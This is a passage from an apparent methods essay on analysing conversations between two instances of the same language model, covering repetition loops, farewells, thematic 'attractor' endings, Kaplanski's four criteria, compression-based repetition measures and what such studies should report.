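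The labels should also allow for unexpected themes. The six phases used by Lopez-Sola and colleagues describe a single progression, from first greetings to symbolic silence. Their judge placed the flood lawsuit in the first phase, "initialization", and a GPT-4.1 nano dialogue that ended with advice on making a PDF in the phase of gratitude. A judge using these phases can detect bliss, but it would miss the pattern if a model's conversations always ended on lawsuits. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also classified its own dialogues, which is another reason to check a sample by hand.

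### Transcripts that end in plans, farewells and loops

The self-dialogues in which GPT-5.2 kept revising plans come from a larger informal experiment published online in 2026. The researchers connected two instances of each model for 30 turns, using the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" and five opening prompts. They found that each model's conversations ended in roughly the same way across the prompts. But all five prompts let the models talk about anything, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want", so the result is little evidence of how consistent the endings would be with seeds on particular subjects.

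GPT-5.2 is the most informative case because the researchers also gave it a subject, climbing. The instances began by asking each other about styles and skill levels, then discussed why route grades differ between gyms. They soon moved on to drafting and refining a one-line reply for someone caught in an argument about grades. By the end, they were repeatedly sending each other "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale".

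By these tests, this run fairly clearly ended in a private loop. Deleting the repeats, or cutting the transcript before the loop, leaves two speakers polishing a sentence about climbing grades. There are no farewells to remove, and a reader who didn't know the seed would still name climbing as the subject. The run resembles those from open invitations only in manner, in that each speaker offers to tailor something and hands back a revised version.

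GPT-5.2 also writes in that manner when it isn't stuck in a loop. In another test, the researchers told it not to design frameworks, number its versions or produce structured documents. When the conversation began with an open invitation, it started naturally, but by turn 22 one instance was offering a branching set of choices for picking a ten-minute task. With the same ban and a seed about climbing, three runs stayed on topic and did not turn into plans, though by the late turns the speakers were tracing the causes of a slip step by step. The manner seems to be a stable habit of the model, with repetition occurring only in some runs.

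Conversations from other models in the collection have to be interpreted differently. The researchers tested Olmo, an open model, at several checkpoints, which are versions saved during training.

| Self-dialogues | Late turns | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo after training on example answers | stock offers of help, repeated word for word from between turns 2 and 11 | loops, with too little text before them to test for a theme |
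| Olmo late in reinforcement learning | in four of five runs, short messages about being present together, with leaf emoji | a theme that shrinks towards a loop |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct, final version | in some runs, goodbyes in new words with the same structure | farewells |
| Claude Opus 4.5, one run | talk of self-awareness, then goodbyes and empty messages | a theme followed by farewells |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | strings of invented cosmic words | manner, unless readers can agree on a subject |

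The second row is the best candidate for a thematic attractor, but four runs out of five give a Wilson interval of 0.38 to 0.96, and all five started from similar invitations. The final Olmo 3.1 Instruct's conversations had no consistent ending.

One reader of the transcripts thought that the prompts sounded "hippie-ish" and might encourage spiritual talk, and suggested a neutral announcement that the conversation was a test. The researchers responded with the climbing runs. These address the objection for GPT-5.2's manner, but not for the spiritual endings of other models. Another reader noticed that the Claude Opus 4.5 instances seemed to know at once that both speakers were AIs, and asked whether those runs had used a different instruction from the reported one. If so, the comparison between models mixes two set-ups.

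A third reader compressed the transcript files to rank the models by repetition. The compression ratio was about 57 for Trinity Large, 34 for Llama 3.3 70B and 11 for GPT-5.2, compared with 3 to 4 for pairs of different models. This order roughly matches the impression from reading the transcripts, but the ratios seem too high. Ordinary prose compresses about two- or threefold, so a ratio of 11 for GPT-5.2's varied text may mean that the files store some of it more than once.

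Repetition within a run and wording shared between runs both raise the compression ratio of a file that contains several runs. Compressing the runs separately and then together would distinguish the two. If five runs compress to 10 kilobytes each separately and 48 together, they share little wording. If they compress to 15 together, they share most of it. The compression program must look back far enough to compare one run with the next.

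### Kaplanski's four criteria

Kaplanski proposed a formal test for whether a loop has an "attractor-like regime". The test covers all runs of one set-up together. A set-up qualifies if it meets at least three of four criteria, and it counts as a "strong attractor" if it meets all four.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Predictable ending | From the state just before the end, a classifier must identify the cluster of the run's late steps with at least 70% accuracy. |
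| Return or stay | Runs must return to earlier points, or stay in one cluster, more than in a null comparison. The excess must be at least two standard deviations of the null values, with an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of at least 0.5. |
| Same result in other embeddings | The rate of return must fall in the same class (below 0.40, 0.40 to 0.70, or above 0.70) with at least two of three embedding models. |
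| Re-entry, contraction or collapse | One of four patterns is enough: late spread between runs from one seed that grows by at most about 1.5% per step; a two-step cycle; a rate of return of at least 0.90 with spread confined to few directions; or more returns after leaving than in the null comparison. |

The null comparisons include shuffled steps and, when a loop has only one speaker, outputs that the model writes from the seed alone.

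Three single-speaker loops qualified as attractor-like. In one, the model continued a growing text. In the other two, each output replaced the previous text, which the model paraphrased in one loop and summarised and negated in the other. The dialogue between a curious user and an assistant was borderline. A second dialogue, in which an explorer questioned an expert about ever narrower subtopics, did not qualify, but it had only one run for each of its 25 seeds. This was too few to measure the spread between runs from the same seed, and missing measurements usually count as failures.

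Runs that merely repeat a sentence would probably meet these criteria. If every run gets stuck at step 15 of 40, each repeating a sentence on a different subject, the final cluster is easy to predict because the text just before the end is the same as in the other late steps. Each run stays in one cluster for 25 steps, and shuffling would break up that stay. Any embedding model gives identical sentences identical embeddings, so the rate of return should hardly depend on which model is used. The spread between runs from the same seed also stops changing, which satisfies the fourth criterion even if those runs are stuck in three different sentences. A spread that grows by 1.5% per step would also satisfy it, though the spread would be 35% larger after 20 steps.

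A loop may fail the second criterion, because shuffling the steps of a run that repeats one sentence from start to finish changes nothing. Such a run would still qualify by meeting the other three. The criteria therefore detect whether runs stop moving or keep returning to earlier states, and by design they count a two-step cycle as a success. They do not test whether runs from different seeds end similarly.

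Kaplanski adds a stricter version of the first criterion that comes closer to doing so. The classifier has to predict a run's late cluster from its tenth step, for families of seeds it has never seen. If each family ended in its own cluster, the classifier could not have learned the right answer. Success therefore means that different families share late clusters, and private loops would fail. Only the continuation loop reached the required 70% with little loss of accuracy from ordinary testing, while the user–assistant dialogue scored 34%. But families such as philosophical and reflective prompts may have shared a cluster from the beginning, in which case they did not converge. Comparing the clusters at the first step with those at the end would show whether they did.

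When the stricter version replaced the original, all three single-speaker loops still met three criteria, so the label "attractor-like" does not require a shared ending. Kaplanski presents the label as a description of where texts lie in an embedding and does not claim that the model has attractors in a deeper sense.

### Loops as attractors in their own right

One could object that this suspicion of loops is unwarranted, because a cycle that draws in nearby trajectories and keeps them is an attractor by the mathematical definition. The definition doesn't require a theme, or a basin that contains distant starting points. A system can have thousands of attractors with tiny basins, and repetition of the sentence "A good loaf takes time" could be one of them.

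An analyst can test whether a repeated sentence is tied to its subject by wording the seed prompt about bread in ten different ways. If most versions end in the same sentence about a loaf, that sentence has a small basin of attraction around the subject of baking. If each version ends in a different sentence, the runs get stuck wherever they happen to be, and what they share is a tendency to keep repeating whatever has been repeated once. Maiti and colleagues observed this tendency in their base models, and noted that their limit of 50 tokens per message may have affected the loops.

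An attractor should also keep a run in place or bring it back after a disturbance, but some loops do neither. In the Claude Opus 4.5 run, the instances exchanged several empty messages until one remarked that their silence had become a loop too, and they said goodbye again. In the disturbance experiment with limited memory, Kaplanski found that 69 of 200 runs changed cluster when they received 400 tokens of foreign text, and by the end only 13 of those had returned to the cluster they had left. This is weak evidence that runs are pulled back, though the other 131 did not visibly move when the text was inserted.

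How much earlier text a model can see may determine how easily it escapes a loop. A reader of the informal transcripts reported having SmolLM-135M, a very small model, continue its own text for 100,000 tokens. When the model could see only the last 64 tokens, it kept escaping from repetition. With 256 tokens in view and the same temperature, it collapsed into repetition by token 15,000 and never recovered. Self-dialogues usually keep far more text in view, so their loops could be harder to escape, but a single small model is weak evidence for this.

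Repetition may also be the last stage of a theme. In the sample dialogues of Lopez-Sola and colleagues, two instances of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite go from discussing mirrors and resonance to repeating "[Presence.]". Qwen3 235B ends with messages that all open "Forever in the quiet" and then vary little. Deleting such turns discards the plainest expression of the theme, so an analyst should report the share of runs that reach the theme both with and without those turns. A more useful test here is to cut the transcript before the loop and look for the theme in what remains. If the theme had already lasted for many turns, the loop is part of it, but if the two began together, the theme may be only the content of the repeated message.

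Comparing runs can answer the separate question of whether a theme makes loops more likely. Suppose 18 of 20 runs that reach a theme of silence by turn 15 later loop, but only 9 of the 20 that don't reach it do. The theme would then seem to encourage repetition, perhaps because talk of silence shortens the turns and leaves less to answer. The comparison should exclude runs that were already looping by turn 15. Otherwise, runs that loop early, and so never reach the theme, would all be counted in the second group.

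### What a study should report

- The exact models, their instructions, how much of the transcript they see, the sampling temperature, the turn limit and whether they can end the conversation.
- Every seed, where it came from, and the number of runs from each.
- What counts as a turn, and how many turns make up an ending.
- The distance between first turns and between endings, for runs from the same seed and from different seeds.
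- How many runs loop, when the loops begin, and whether different seeds lead to the same words.
- The share of runs that reach each ending, with an interval, before and after removing repeats and farewells.
- The embedding models, and how far apart they place unrelated turns of the same length.
- Who labelled the endings, what they knew about the runs, and how well they agreed.
- The complete transcripts, including runs that fit none of the labels.
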